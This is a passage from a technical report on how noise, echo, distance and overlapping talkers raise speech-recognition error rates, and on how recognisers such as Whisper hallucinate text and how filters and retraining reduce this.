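The weak points also differed by language. Distant speech raised Qwen2-Audio's character error rate from 9.1% to 10.1% in Chinese, but from 12.7% to 57.0% in Korean. Testing the system only in Chinese would not have revealed the problem in Korean.

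The most striking result comes from noise placed between fragments of speech, without covering the words. Tay and colleagues inserted three or five stretches of steady artificial noise into each recording. Each stretch lasted 0.2 or 0.4 seconds, for a total of at most two seconds. Average WER rose from 4.1% to 6.7% for read English and from 19.9% to 87.6% for conversational English.

This increase must come from mismatch rather than information loss, since the words were as audible as before. The systems had not learned to ignore such interruptions. The average error rates reached 138.7% in Japanese conversation and 140.5% in Korean. An error rate can exceed 100% only when a system adds text, so at least some of the systems were writing words that nobody had said, a failure known as hallucination.

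It is less clear how many of the seven systems failed in this way, because each system's published score for conversation is an average over the four languages. A few very bad results in English could account for much of the 87.6%. But the problem was not limited to weak systems. Across the four languages, Gemini 3 Pro had an average error rate of 3.8% on clean read speech and 61.2% on conversation with inserted noise.

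Tay and colleagues also asked people to transcribe samples from the whole benchmark, and the transcribers' average error rate was 4.7%. This average covers all the conditions together, so it does not show how well people did under any one of them. But it suggests that most of the words were still recoverable, and that better recognisers could avoid many of the errors.

### How averages hide the worst cases

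An average over systems or recordings can hide very bad ones. If a recogniser gets one word wrong in each of 100 ten-word requests, WER is 10%. If it transcribes 80 of those requests perfectly and gets five words wrong in each of the other 20, WER is still 10%, but a fifth of the requests are probably useless.

The 90th percentile (P90), the error rate that 90% of the recordings do not exceed, distinguishes these cases. In the example, it is 10% when the errors are spread evenly and 50% when they are concentrated in a fifth of the requests.

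Tay and colleagues plotted overall WER and P90 for Qwen2-Audio as they increased the reverberation in recordings of read English and Chinese. Overall WER rose gradually. P90 rose faster, and the results for individual recordings spread further apart, so a growing minority of recordings had high error rates while overall WER still looked acceptable. The researchers used an algorithm that finds bends in curves to locate the "elbow", the level of reverberation at which P90 begins to climb more steeply.

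The researchers propose the elbow as a practical limit. A company could advise customers not to use the product in rooms beyond it, or have the assistant decline to act on what it hears there. However, the researchers demonstrated it for only one system and one type of damage, and each product would need its own curve. The elbow also marks where failures start to increase faster, which may not be where they become too frequent. If one request in ten already fails badly in a quiet room, a system may be unfit for use long before its elbow.

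### The cost of echo alone

*RIR-Mega-Speech* (2026) measures the effect of reverberation alone by combining audiobook recordings with simulated room responses, without adding noise. The word error rate (WER) of Whisper small rose from 5.20% on the clean recordings to 7.70% on the reverberant ones, a relative increase of 48%. Errors increased steadily with reverberation time (RT60) and fell as the direct sound became stronger relative to the reflections.

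In the WildASR tests, reverberation raised the average WER on read English by 5.3 points, about twice the increase in the other experiment. Most of this difference comes from Nova 2, whose WER rose by 24.9 points. The average for the other six systems rose by about 2 points, from 3.8% to 5.9%, and Whisper Large V3's WER rose by 2.6 points. The two experiments used different rooms, recordings and versions of Whisper, so the close match is partly luck. Still, both show that reverberation alone adds only a few points to the WER of most of these recognisers when people read clearly in an otherwise silent room.

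Reverberation causes more trouble with conversation than with clearly read speech. It added an average of 12 points to the error rate for conversational English. Tay and colleagues suggest that spontaneous speech is harder because it varies more. People also swallow syllables in conversation, which leaves the recogniser with less information when reflections smear the sound. Requests to a voice assistant are probably between the two in difficulty, since they are short and deliberate but not read aloud.

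### Simulated rooms with noise in them

The Far-Field ASR Leaderboard, the public ranking based on the benchmark by Saini and colleagues, tests speech recognisers on recordings with both echo and noise. Treble Technologies, which makes acoustic simulation software, launched it in June 2026 with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Treble Technologies, 2026). Developers submit a recogniser, and the organisers run it on secret recordings so that nobody can train a model on the answers.

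According to *FFASR Leaderboard*, a summary on a personal website, the organisers placed 2,000 clean speech samples in 14 furnished rooms. The rooms range from 20 to 470 cubic metres and include bathrooms, offices, classrooms and restaurants. Each scene has one speaker and up to three noise sources, some continuous and some sudden. Each condition has about eight hours of audio.

The simulation is more detailed than the image-source method. At high frequencies, it traces the paths sound takes, much as that method does. At low frequencies, where sound bends around furniture and resonates between walls, it solves the wave equation.

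A recogniser's rank depends on its results in four conditions, the clean recordings and three bands of SNR. Saini and colleagues found that mean WER roughly doubled with each step from the clean recordings to the noisiest band, where it reached 41.3%. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments of how errors depend on the amount of noise. The first increase has several causes, because that step adds a room, a greater distance and some noise at once, while the two later increases mainly reflect noise.

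The noisiest band produced far more frequent errors than distance or reverberation did for read speech in the WildASR tests, even though some simulated microphones in those tests were 16 metres away. The comparison is loose because the systems and rooms differed, but it suggests that noise causes most of the errors in recognising speech from across a room.

A smart speaker might do better than 41.3% in the same room. The leaderboard tests recognisers on a single microphone signal, whereas many devices combine several microphones and subtract their own playback. *FFASR Leaderboard* lists microphone arrays, echo cancellation and scenes with several people talking among its planned additions.

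The same summary warns that the scoring may favour models related to Whisper, because the organisers standardise spelling and number formats according to Whisper's conventions before counting errors. This could affect a recogniser's rank, but it has less effect on how much its errors increase in noise, because the same rules apply to the clean and the noisy transcripts and any penalty largely cancels out.

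#### Do the simulated rooms match real ones?

These results all depend on the simulation being realistic. Pind (2026) states in *Beyond the Lab* that the simulations closely match measurements from physical rooms, but gives no figures. Pind is the founder and chief executive of Treble Technologies, which sells simulation software and ready-made far-field speech datasets for training and testing recognisers. The company therefore benefits if developers conclude that clean test recordings are inadequate and that they should use simulated rooms instead.

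The company's choice of rooms, distances and noise levels affects how large the losses appear. A recogniser trained on the company's simulated rooms might also do better on the leaderboard than in a real room, because the same software would have produced both the training data and the test. The company's interest does not make the results wrong, however, and other sources also provide evidence that clean tests are inadequate.

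Treble Technologies' *ASR leaderboard* compares each model's word error rate (WER) in measured and simulated conditions, so developers can check whether the simulation would have predicted their own model's errors with measured room acoustics. For them, this is a better test than comparing sound waves, since two recordings can look different on a graph and still cause the same errors. However, the measurements come from a laboratory, so a good match would be weaker evidence that the simulation predicts errors in a bathroom or a restaurant.

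Simpler tests need similar caution. Cohere (2026) trained its recogniser on speech with added background noise at 0 to 30 dB, and the model reached the top of the Open ASR Leaderboard with an average WER of 5.42%. A test that adds the same sort of noise in the same range would test such a model in conditions close to those it was trained on. In Baranger and Maison's experiment, training with added noise helped less when the test noise came from an unrelated collection.

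### What adding noise leaves out

The people in these recordings spoke in quiet places, so their voices lack the changes that noise causes. Setting the SNR accounts for the change in loudness but not the change in pronunciation, which could make recognition easier or harder.

Tay and colleagues took recordings of English-speaking children and generated artificial children's voices from the same transcripts. Whisper Large V3 had a WER of 21.7% on the real voices and 3.7% on the artificial ones, which had roughly the right pitch but lacked the hesitations and unsteady articulation of real children. The comparison concerns age rather than noise, but speech recorded in a quiet studio and mixed with kitchen noise could similarly lack features of real speech in a kitchen.

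Most of these tests also keep the speaker in one place. A person cooking turns towards the stove and walks to the fridge while talking, so the path from mouth to microphone changes mid-sentence. The Far-Field ASR Leaderboard includes some recordings with a moving speaker, but they do not count towards the ranking.

Testing one kind of damage at a time does not show what several kinds do together, because their effects do not simply add up. In the two-word device of the previous section, the offset and the extra spread together added fewer errors than the sum of what each added alone. In a real recogniser, the combined loss could equally be larger than the sum, for example if echo smears the sounds that the noise has left audible. Researchers can test combinations that they think of, such as a fan in a tiled room, but they are less likely to think of more complicated ones, such as a person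 speaking with their mouth full in a tiled room while a fan runs and a kettle boils.

The recordings of meetings and dinner parties tested by Shah and colleagues contain many such combinations. Whisper large scored 3.1 for added background noise and 4.5 for echo and room acoustics, but 40.9 for the parties and meetings when the microphone was far away. It still scored 34.9 with a microphone close to each speaker, so distance accounts for only a small part of the difficulty. Because these recordings have no clean version, the researchers had to compare them with audiobooks, and dinner guests talk very differently from professional readers, even in a quiet room.

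## Recordings made in real rooms, and the comparison with human listeners

Dinner parties and meetings are difficult test material because nobody decides in advance what people will say or which noises will interrupt them, so speech researchers began with simpler tasks. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) describes the Aurora challenges, a series of public competitions that ran from 2000 to 2006. Teams had to build systems that recognised short utterances from one speaker at a time, over a hands-free telephone or in a car.

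The CHiME challenges ("computational hearing in multisource environments") followed in 2011 and began with speech in the home. The first four had only one speaker at a time and relied wholly or partly on artificial mixtures of speech and noise. Such mixtures are easy to make, and they let the organisers set the SNR exactly and test the noise removal separately from the recogniser.

Artificial mixtures leave out much of what people do in conversation, such as interrupting each other, murmuring "mm-hmm" while someone else is talking, or walking off to the kitchen mid-sentence. Researchers had been recording real meetings since the early 2000s, and in 2018 the fifth CHiME challenge switched to real recordings of friends cooking and eating together at home. Unlike mixtures, these recordings suffered from lost data and drifting device clocks, which left some of them several seconds out of step.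 The organisers had to use video to realign them before CHiME-6 in 2020.

### Dinner parties, interviews and office meetings

The seventh and eighth challenges, in 2023 and 2024, tested whether one system could work in several settings. The rules barred teams from telling the system which setting it was in, how many people were present or where the microphones were. Nine teams entered 32 systems across the two challenges.

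Each system had to transcribe what everyone said and identify who said it. Cornell and colleagues count a word as correct only if the system assigns it to the right speaker and places it within five seconds of the right time. A correct word under the wrong speaker counts as two errors, because it is missing from one person's transcript and added to another's. This measure is therefore stricter than the plain word error rate (WER) used in the earlier experiments.

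*Microphone Array geometry-independent Multi-Talker Distant ASR* (2025), which describes the Japanese company NTT's entry, gives results for CHiME-8. The table compares the top system, from the team STCON, with a baseline system the organisers supplied as a starting point. "Overlap" is the share of time in which two or more people speak at once.

| Setting | People | Microphones | Overlap | Error, top system | Error, baseline |
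|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner parties at home, several rooms | 4 | 24 | 26.7% | 33.1% | 73.8% |
| Dinner parties in a single room | 4 | 35 | 24.9% | 19.9% | 57.1% |
| Interviews | 2 | 10 | 13.9% | 10.9% | 23.2% |
| Office meetings | 4 to 8 | 7 | 29.6% | 14.6% | 72.0% |
| Average | | | | 19.6% | 56.5% |

One entry did even worse than the baseline, but the organisers disqualified it because its team had not submitted a description of the system.

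In the office meetings, the top system's error rate was about a fifth of the baseline's. Both systems received the same recordings, so information loss cannot explain the gap. In the dinner parties at home, even the best systems got about one word in three wrong, although almost all the teams combined several recognisers.

The challenges also show how a system tuned for one setting can fail in another. STCON's entry for CHiME-7 was that year's best at the home dinner parties but did poorly on the interviews, because the team had tuned it so closely to the parties that it detected too many speakers in conversations between two people. Similarly, when the organisers adjusted their baselines to handle the office meetings added in CHiME-8, the baselines made more errors in the three older settings. The trade-off was avoidable, since the CHiME-8 systems from STCON and NTT handled the meetings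 and still outperformed the best CHiME-7 systems on average across the older settings.

A smart speaker would probably not match the top results on the same recordings. The teams processed complete recordings after the event, and one of the most efficient entries needed almost 2.5 seconds of computing for each second of sound, which is too slow for someone waiting for a light to go off. But an assistant has an easier task, because it only needs to follow one person for a few seconds.

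### Why overlapping talkers cause extra errors

In an SNR measurement, everything except the wanted voice counts as noise. This is reasonable for a fan, which mainly makes the words harder to recognise. A second talker does that too, but also adds other words. Even if the recogniser transcribes these perfectly, they count as errors if it assigns them to the wrong person.

The amount of overlapping speech does not predict the error rate. The office meetings have more overlap than either kind of dinner party, yet the top system made fewer errors on them. SNR also varies within a room. In the interviews, the quality of the same utterance typically differed by about 10 dB between the best and worst microphones. Some microphones stood far from the speakers and close to ventilation.

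A system that transcribes several people has to work out who spoke when, a task called diarization. Every team did this first, then used the result to separate the voices with a method called guided source separation, and then ran the recogniser. A mistake about who was speaking therefore affects both the separation and the transcript.

Miscounting the speakers can be especially damaging. An improved version of NTT's system found too many speakers in two of the 23 interviews. In one, it counted a single person as two, and the error rate reached about 85% even though the system had transcribed the speech well. When the researchers gave the system the correct number of speakers, its error rate for the interviews fell from 13.8% to 10.8%. The average for all four settings fell only from 20.8% to 19.2%, because many miscounts affected few words.

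Cornell and colleagues show how heavily the scoring penalises attributing words to the wrong speaker. They assigned speaker labels at random in otherwise correct transcripts of the office meetings, and the error rate was 114%. Deleting half the words at random while keeping the correct labels gave an error rate of only 49.8%.

In CHiME-7, teams could also run their systems with the correct speaking times supplied. For the best systems, at least, this reduced errors noticeably at the home dinner parties but much less in the other settings. Much of the difficulty at those parties therefore came from working out who was speaking, rather than recognising the words once a voice was isolated. An assistant that answers a single user avoids some of this, but it still has to ignore a guest who talks over the request.

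### Several conversations at once

The ninth challenge, which concluded in 2026, included a task with much more overlapping speech. For *A Cocktail-Party Benchmark*, Nguyen, Zmolikova and colleagues (2025) recorded up to eight people around a table holding up to four conversations at once. A 360-degree camera with a built-in microphone stood in the middle, half a metre to two metres from each person. The system had to transcribe each person separately and work out who was talking with whom.

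Baseline systems that used only the sound had a WER above 100%. The best baseline that also used video of people's lips had a WER of 49.9%, and most of that system's errors were added words. Extra training on recordings from the challenge accounted for only 5.5 points of its advantage of more than 50 points over the sound-only systems. In 2026, one entrant reduced the WER on the same recordings to 33.7%, and another, which merged the outputs of several versions of its system, reduced it to 31.4%.

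Lip movements are a second source of information, like the second microphone in the two-word example. Even when the sound is clear, a system needs the video to know whose words to write down, because the task identifies each person by the position of their face. Sound-only systems lack this information, so their very high error rates do not show that most of the words were inaudible.

### The same words, near and far

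Researchers can isolate the effect of distance by recording the same words with one microphone at the speaker's mouth and another across the room. The AMI collection of office meetings, from 2005, contains such recordings. Pind reports a comparison by George Saon of IBM Research, who found that WER was about 2.5 to 4 times as high at the distant microphones as at the close ones, depending on the recogniser.

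This comparison avoids a weakness of artificial mixtures, because the speakers were in the room and had adapted their voices to it. But Pind does not name the recognisers or give the error rates behind the ratios. Those rates matter because a fourfold increase from 2% to 8% would leave a recogniser useful for many purposes, while the same increase from 10% would make it wrong about 40% of the time.

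The range is at least plausible given the results from the simulated rooms of Saini and colleagues, where mean WER was 2.3 times the clean figure when the SNR was 14 dB or above, and 4.7 times between 6 and 14 dB. The agreement is only rough, because people in the AMI meetings were conversing and those in the simulated rooms were reading aloud. A microphone across the room also picks up the other participants much more strongly than a headset does, so the AMI ratios reflect overlapping speech as well as echo and noise.

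Shah and colleagues' scores for meetings and parties suggest a smaller effect of distance, but those scores are adjusted for how badly the sound is damaged. If the distant recordings are more damaged, the adjustment shrinks the difference between near and far. The AMI ratios are therefore a better guide to how many more errors a user would see when speaking from a distance.

Meetings remain difficult for speech recognisers after two decades of work on AMI. Cornell and colleagues put the best error rates on that collection above about 20% when the system must also identify who spoke. By contrast, Cohere's recogniser topped the main English ranking with an average error rate of 5.42%. According to *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), AMI is only one of the eight collections in that average, and most of the others consist of audiobooks, talks, financial calls and parliamentary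 speeches. A recogniser can therefore have a low average and still perform poorly in meetings.

### What real recordings leave uncertain

The home-party recordings produced more errors than the single-room ones, but they also had more background noise, more movement between rooms and more informal speech. The error rates do not show how much each contributed, because a dinner party cannot be repeated with the same conversation and only one condition changed, such as the extractor fan being switched off.

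The recordings also cover few situations. The test set for the home dinner parties contains just over five hours of recordings from two parties, with eight people in all. The single-room parties all took place in the same room, with the microphones in the same positions. All four settings are in English, and the teams knew in advance which settings they would face. The office meetings were partly staged, with a professional actor guiding the discussion. *Summary of the NOTSOFAR-1 Challenge* (2025), which covers a separate competition on the same meetings, describes a simulated training dataset that the organisers used to supplement the real recordings.

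None of these collections was designed to record people giving commands to a voice assistant, so the error rates from party recordings do not predict a smart speaker's error rate at the same party.

Transcripts are another source of uncertainty. For the recordings of several simultaneous conversations, annotators listened to each person's own microphone, divided the speech into pieces of at most 15 seconds and marked what they could not understand. For the office meetings, two people transcribed the speech without software, so that a recogniser's mistakes would not influence them. For the interviews, Whisper drafted the transcript of the interviewer's words and people corrected it. Any mistakes they missed could favour systems related to Whisper.

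Some transcripts and scoring rules were wrong. CHiME-6 mistakenly scored the first minute of each party, although nobody had transcribed the speech in it, so words recognised correctly there counted as errors. The organisers fixed this only in the next challenge. NTT's researchers also judged part of the CHiME-8 training transcripts unreliable. When their recogniser's output differed from a transcript in more than 30% of the characters, they replaced the transcript with that output and gave the example very little weight in training.

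Annotators usually work from microphones close to the speakers, so an accurate transcript does not prove that the words were audible across the room. To separate mismatch from information loss, researchers also need to test whether people can make out the words from the same sound the recogniser receives.

### Recognisers against human listeners

A standard measure of how well someone understands speech in noise is the speech reception threshold (SRT), the SNR at which the listener recognises half the words. Hearing specialists find it by playing sentences at different noise levels. A lower threshold is better. If one listener's threshold is −7 dB and another's is −1 dB, the second needs an SNR 6 dB higher, or about four times the speech power for the same noise.

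Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, applied this test to Whisper with sentences that specialists use to diagnose hearing loss. On unpredictable American English sentences without room effects, the largest model performed like a person with mild hearing loss.

With German speech, Whisper's threshold was 4.9 dB worse, so the speech needed about three times as much power relative to the noise. Whisper's training data contains much more English than German, so this difference probably comes largely from training rather than from the sound.

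The gap between Whisper and human listeners was wider in rooms with reverberation. Hoffner and colleagues found that it reached at least 5.9 dB there for German speech, a factor of almost four in power. That is more than the 5 dB difference that Miles and colleagues measured between an open-plan office and a living room with the television on.

These thresholds are the noise levels at which half the words are lost, which is far too many for a useful assistant. The gap may be different at noise levels where a recogniser gets 95% of the words right.

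#### What a human advantage proves

If people recognise words that a speech recogniser misses in the same recording, information loss did not cause the recogniser's errors on those words. Tay and colleagues' transcribers provided evidence of this kind, with an error rate of 4.7%.

The comparison is fair only if the listeners and Whisper receive the same information. People can use the differences between what their two ears hear to separate a voice from noise that comes from another direction, but Whisper receives a single audio channel. If the listeners in the reverberant rooms heard the sound with both ears, part of their advantage came from information that Whisper did not have. More training would not remove that part of the advantage, but adding a second microphone might.

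People, like recognisers, guess words from context. Unpredictable sentences limit this guessing, so they better show how much each can recognise from the sound itself.

Cornell and colleagues note that speech recognisers match or surpass people on several widely used tests, mostly of telephone speech and audiobooks with one speaker close to the microphone. These conditions are easier than a noisy room, so the results do not imply that recognisers would match people there.

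A recogniser may detect patterns that people miss, so a recording that people cannot understand may still contain enough information to recognise the speech. Hoffner and colleagues extrapolate from the difference between the two languages that Whisper could outperform people with normal hearing on English speech in noise without reverberation. On unpredictable English sentences, however, they measured Whisper's performance as equivalent to mild hearing loss. The type of sentence may explain this discrepancy.

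## When speech recognisers write words nobody said

Hallucinations, like those that Tay and colleagues provoked with brief noise between words, are a particular problem for a voice assistant because an invented sentence looks like any other request. A garbled transcript often looks wrong, so the assistant can ask the user to repeat the request.

### How a faint sound becomes a fluent sentence

Whisper, like many other recognisers, chooses each piece of text by weighing the sound against the text so far.

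Suppose the transcript so far is "turn off the kitchen" and the next word is either "light" or "fan". Users ask for the light nine times as often. If someone says "fan" clearly, the sound might fit "fan" 1,000 times better than "light", so the odds are 1,000 to 9 for "fan". If noise covers most of the word and the sound fits "fan" only twice as well, the odds are 9 to 2 for "light", a probability of 82%. With no speech at all, the sound fits both words equally well, and the choice depends entirely on what people usually say.

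The network predicts each word partly from the words it has already written, whether or not anyone said them. An invented word therefore leads to others that fit it, and the sentence stays grammatical while matching the audio less and less. The same process can produce loops, in which each repetition of a phrase makes another more likely.

The network writes nothing only if it predicts the end of the text before the first word. Zolkepli (2026) argues in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* that Whisper is worst at stopping, because its training rewarded fluent text. Whisper also estimates the probability that a recording contains no speech, and its standard software discards the text when that estimate exceeds 0.6. But Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) point out in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* that the same part of the network produces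 both the text and the estimate, so the estimate is not an independent check.

Other recognisers work through the sound frame by frame. In a design called CTC (connectionist temporal classification), the network assigns each frame either a piece of text or a "blank", without considering its earlier output. Frames with no recognisable speech mostly get blanks, so a faint word tends to go missing or come out misspelt. A related design, the transducer, also steps through the frames and can output blanks, but it takes earlier output into account.

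Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, tested one recogniser of each kind on 10,058 English recordings from the WildASR benchmark. They flagged transcripts that, with few exceptions, shared no run of four words with what the person had said. In a short sentence, one wrong word can be enough for that, so they used a language model to check which flagged transcripts were fluent text on another subject. There was 1 such case among the CTC recogniser's 185 flagged transcripts and 8 among the transducer's 116. Allowing for cases the flag missed, the transducer's total is about 36, or 0.4% of the recordings.

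These recognisers made many other errors. With noise between fragments of read speech, the CTC model had a word error rate (WER) of 17.3% and the transducer 11.9%, compared with an average of 6.7% for the seven systems that Tay and colleagues tested. The study does not show how many of the errors were dropped words.

### An audit of recorded interviews

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues audited OpenAI's Whisper service in 2023 using interviews from AphasiaBank, a research collection (*Careless Whisper*, 2024). Some of the 437 speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the others had no speech impairment. They talked about their lives, described pictures and retold fairy tales.

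The researchers cut the interviews into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and ran them through Whisper in April and again in May. Invented text usually changed between runs, while text based on the audio stayed much the same. For example, one person said "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper transcribed this almost correctly both times, but in April it added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and in May one about dipping sticks in egg wash. They picked out segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript, then checked them by hand.

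The researchers confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The true number was probably higher, because their method missed any hallucination that was identical in both runs.

The two runs produced 312 transcripts with invented text, and the researchers judged 38% of these potentially harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19%, and false names, relationships or illnesses in 13%. In 8%, the invented text imitated an authority, for example by thanking viewers or directing them to a website. Some transcripts fell into more than one group.

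Hallucinations occurred in 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from other speakers. The researchers suspected that pauses contributed, since on average 41% of the recording time for people with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% for the other speakers. In their statistical model, a difference of that size raises the odds of a hallucination by about 28%. Ten extra spoken words raise the odds by about 75%, so pauses are only part of the explanation.

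When the researchers reran the 187 segments in December 2023, only 12 still produced hallucinations. Chance is unlikely to explain most of this fall, because the two spring runs had produced invented text in 312 of 374 attempts. OpenAI had updated Whisper in late November. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies produced no invented text on the same segments, but the comparison was unfair to Whisper because the researchers had chosen segments on which Whisper failed and did not look for ones on which the other services failed.

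### What Whisper writes when nobody is speaking

In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) tested Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 recordings without speech, so any word in the transcripts had to be invented. The recordings were of animals, machines, weather, artificial noise and silence, and Whisper wrote words for 40.3% of them.

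Whisper often wrote the same few phrases. "Thank you" made up 24.8% of the hallucinations and "thanks for watching" 10.3%, and the ten most common outputs accounted for more than half. Others included subtitle credits. The researchers attribute this largely to Whisper's training on transcripts of online videos.

The length of the recording also affected the results. When the researchers cut or extended 200 sounds to fixed lengths, Whisper wrote words for 52.1% of them at 1 second, 11.6% at 10 seconds and 62.3% at 30 seconds. The 1-second result is the most relevant to a voice assistant, because if a passing noise sets off the wake-word detector, the recogniser may receive a short recording with no request in it and write a request anyway.

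Noise before or after real speech can also cause hallucinations. The researchers took 80 recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly, each about 10 seconds long, and added other sounds before the speech, after it or both. Loops or known invented phrases appeared in 0.3% of the transcripts when the added sounds lasted 1 second, and in 44.5% when they lasted 30 seconds. Letting the noise continue under the speech made little further difference, so the stretches without speech caused most of the hallucinations in this test.

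Such rates depend heavily on the software around the model. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tested Whisper on everyday sounds from the FSD50K collection and found that it produced text in 21.4% of cases with its standard no-speech filter on. Zolkepli used a different selection from the same collection and different settings, and found words in 89.9%. The filter probably explains much of the gap. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a popular program for running models on servers, has no setting for that filter, so a developer who switches to it may get more invented text from the same model.

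### Counting inventions instead of words

Tay and colleagues give the example of "no I can" transcribed as "no I can't". This reverses the meaning, but in a 50-word message it would raise the word error rate (WER) by only 2 percentage points.

Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, therefore proposed a separate measure, the hallucination error rate (HER):

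HER = recordings with a hallucination ÷ all recordings

GPT-4o mini, a language model, compares each transcript with the words actually spoken and labels it as correct, a hallucination or another kind of error. The table shows some of the results for Whisper large-v3.

| Recordings | WER | HER |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Audiobooks, noisy version | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Medical consultations | 19.2% | 4.5% |
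| Supreme Court hearings | 18.8% | 15.4% |
| Office meetings | 23.4% | 10.1% |
| Speech in the home | 32.4% | 15.8% |

The medical and court recordings had almost the same WER, but hallucinations were more than three times as common in the court recordings. A developer who looked only at WER would have missed this difference.

Atwany and colleagues also measured how far each collection differed from audiobooks in the models' internal representations. HER was higher for collections that differed more, with a correlation of 0.91. However, the collections differ in vocabulary, accent and speaking style as well as sound quality, so the correlation does not show how much noise contributes.

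The measure is also imprecise. On transcripts with many errors, two people agreed with each other 71% of the time, and GPT-4o mini agreed with a person 60% of the time. GPT-4o mini compared only the texts, so it could class a badly misheard sentence as an invention. This may explain why wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, which label the sound frame by frame, had HERs of 22.7% and 29.5% on the office meetings, well above Whisper's 10.1%. That result conflicts with Atwany and colleagues' conclusion that such models hallucinate less relative to their total errors.

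Short requests appear especially risky. Tay and colleagues tested seven systems on English recordings of fewer than six words, and HER ranged from 20.5% for GPT-4o Transcribe to 38.5% for Scribe V1, with Gemini 3 Pro at 27.3%. Some of these cases may be ordinary mishearings, since one wrong word can change the whole meaning of a two-word command. The rates were 6.1 to 12.4% on speech cut off mid-sentence, which can happen when endpointing comes too early.

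### Filters and their side effects

The simplest remedy is a speech detector that removes stretches without speech before the audio reaches the recogniser. Another is to delete repeated text and phrases the recogniser is known to invent from the transcript. Barański and colleagues compared the two on speech with up to 30 seconds of other sounds added at either end. The table gives Whisper's word error rate (WER).

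| Treatment | Noise only around the speech | Noise also under the speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 104.8% | 112.0% |
| WebRTC speech detector | 68.3% | 75.4% |
| Whisper's setting for skipping long silences | 39.8% | 53.7% |
| Deleting loops and listed phrases | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Silero speech detector | 8.0% | 10.8% |
| Silero, then deleting loops and phrases | 6.5% | 9.4% |

The choice of detector made a large difference, but the noise was 9 dB weaker than the speech, and many homes are noisier than that. In louder noise, a detector may discard a real request, and then the assistant does not respond.

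Filters that remove commonly hallucinated phrases can also delete real speech. Barański and colleagues left "thank you" off their list because people say it so often, even though it was the most common hallucination. Zolkepli compiled a much longer list of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. Of Whisper large-v3's outputs, 53.6% exactly matched a phrase on the list when the recording had no speech, compared with about a fifth when it did. Some of the matches on recordings with speech could be what the person said. Zolkepli concludes that such a list works only after another method has established that nobody was speaking.

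A filter also misses phrases that are not on its list. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala built their filter from only 1,200 recordings. On three collections of everyday sounds, it reduced the average share of recordings with invented text from 47.2% to 44.1%. A speech detector reduced the share to 5.2% and rejected none of the audiobook recordings they used to check for lost speech.

#### Changing the model itself

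Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala also tried to suppress hallucinations inside Whisper. They compared its internal activity on sounds that triggered text with its activity on sounds that did not, and identified the main directions in which the two differed. They then subtracted the part of the activity that lay along those directions:

new activity = h − α(hBᵀ)B

Here h is the list of numbers representing one layer's activity, B contains the directions, and α sets how much to remove. Doing this for every recording cut the average rate of invented text to 0.85%, but Whisper then rejected 10.5% of clear audiobook recordings as containing no speech. When the method was applied only if Whisper's own no-speech estimate was at least 0.05, Whisper rejected 2.9% of the clear recordings, and the average rate of invented text was 4.1%. This version also raised WER on clear speech from 4.1% to 6.2%, compared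 with 2.7% with the speech detector. A developer who can run a separate detector therefore has little reason to prefer this method.

Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) made a similar change at an earlier stage of Whisper in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*. The change reduced the hallucination rate on sounds without speech from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech.

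Retraining can also reduce invented words. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 80% with no loss of accuracy on speech. However, a model trained on many recordings with empty transcripts can also leave out real speech. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper adapted to Malay, whose training included such recordings. It wrote words for only 9.3% of sounds without speech, compared with 80.7% for the model it was adapted from. But it recovered only 41.1% of spoken phrases, down from 68.0%, and wrote nothing for 58% of recordings of repeated words. Specialising in Malay probably caused some of this loss, because the spoken phrases came from 83 languages.

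Zolkepli's own experiment gives a cleaner comparison, using 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether their training data included synthetic speech of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. Including this speech gave the model examples of when to transcribe a phrase as well as when to leave it out. In 31 pairs, it reduced invented text on real recordings without speech, and in 32 it increased the share of spoken phrases that the model recovered.

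The best model wrote words for 47.8% of those recordings, down from 99.9% for the original. Both rates are high partly because Zolkepli selected recordings on which a model had already failed. The new model recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases, up from 69.8%. However, its average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8%.

### Newer recognisers

Speech recognisers other than Whisper also hallucinate. In *Whisper-Aware LLM*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three more recent systems on 1,000 recordings of machine hum, wind and other noise, some with speech too faint to transcribe. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of the recordings without usable speech, and Fun-ASR did so for 29.3%. The researchers had chosen sounds likely to cause false transcripts, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

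Their own model estimates how reliable the sound is and passes this estimate to the part that writes the text. It produced text for 4.5% of the recordings, compared with 35.5% for a model built on the same base without this step. It also made fewer errors on whispered speech than the three other systems, so the reduction did not come from ignoring faint voices.

The three systems date from 2024 to early 2026, so these results do not show whether audio models released in late 2026 still invent text. Many products will still have the problem because older recognisers remain in wide use. According to Zolkepli, developers were still downloading Whisper large-v3 about 4.6 million times a month in 2026, eight times as often as its nearest open rival.

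## Tests of whole assistants in noise

An assistant can transcribe a request perfectly and still fail to do what the user asked. To find out what problems noise causes for the user, researchers have to test the whole assistant and check the outcome.

### How failures combine across stages

Suppose an assistant detects its wake word in 97% of requests, waits for the end of the sentence in 96%, recognises the important words in 92% and chooses the right action in 95%. If a failure at one stage has no connection with failures at the others, the share of requests that succeed is:

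0.97 × 0.96 × 0.92 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

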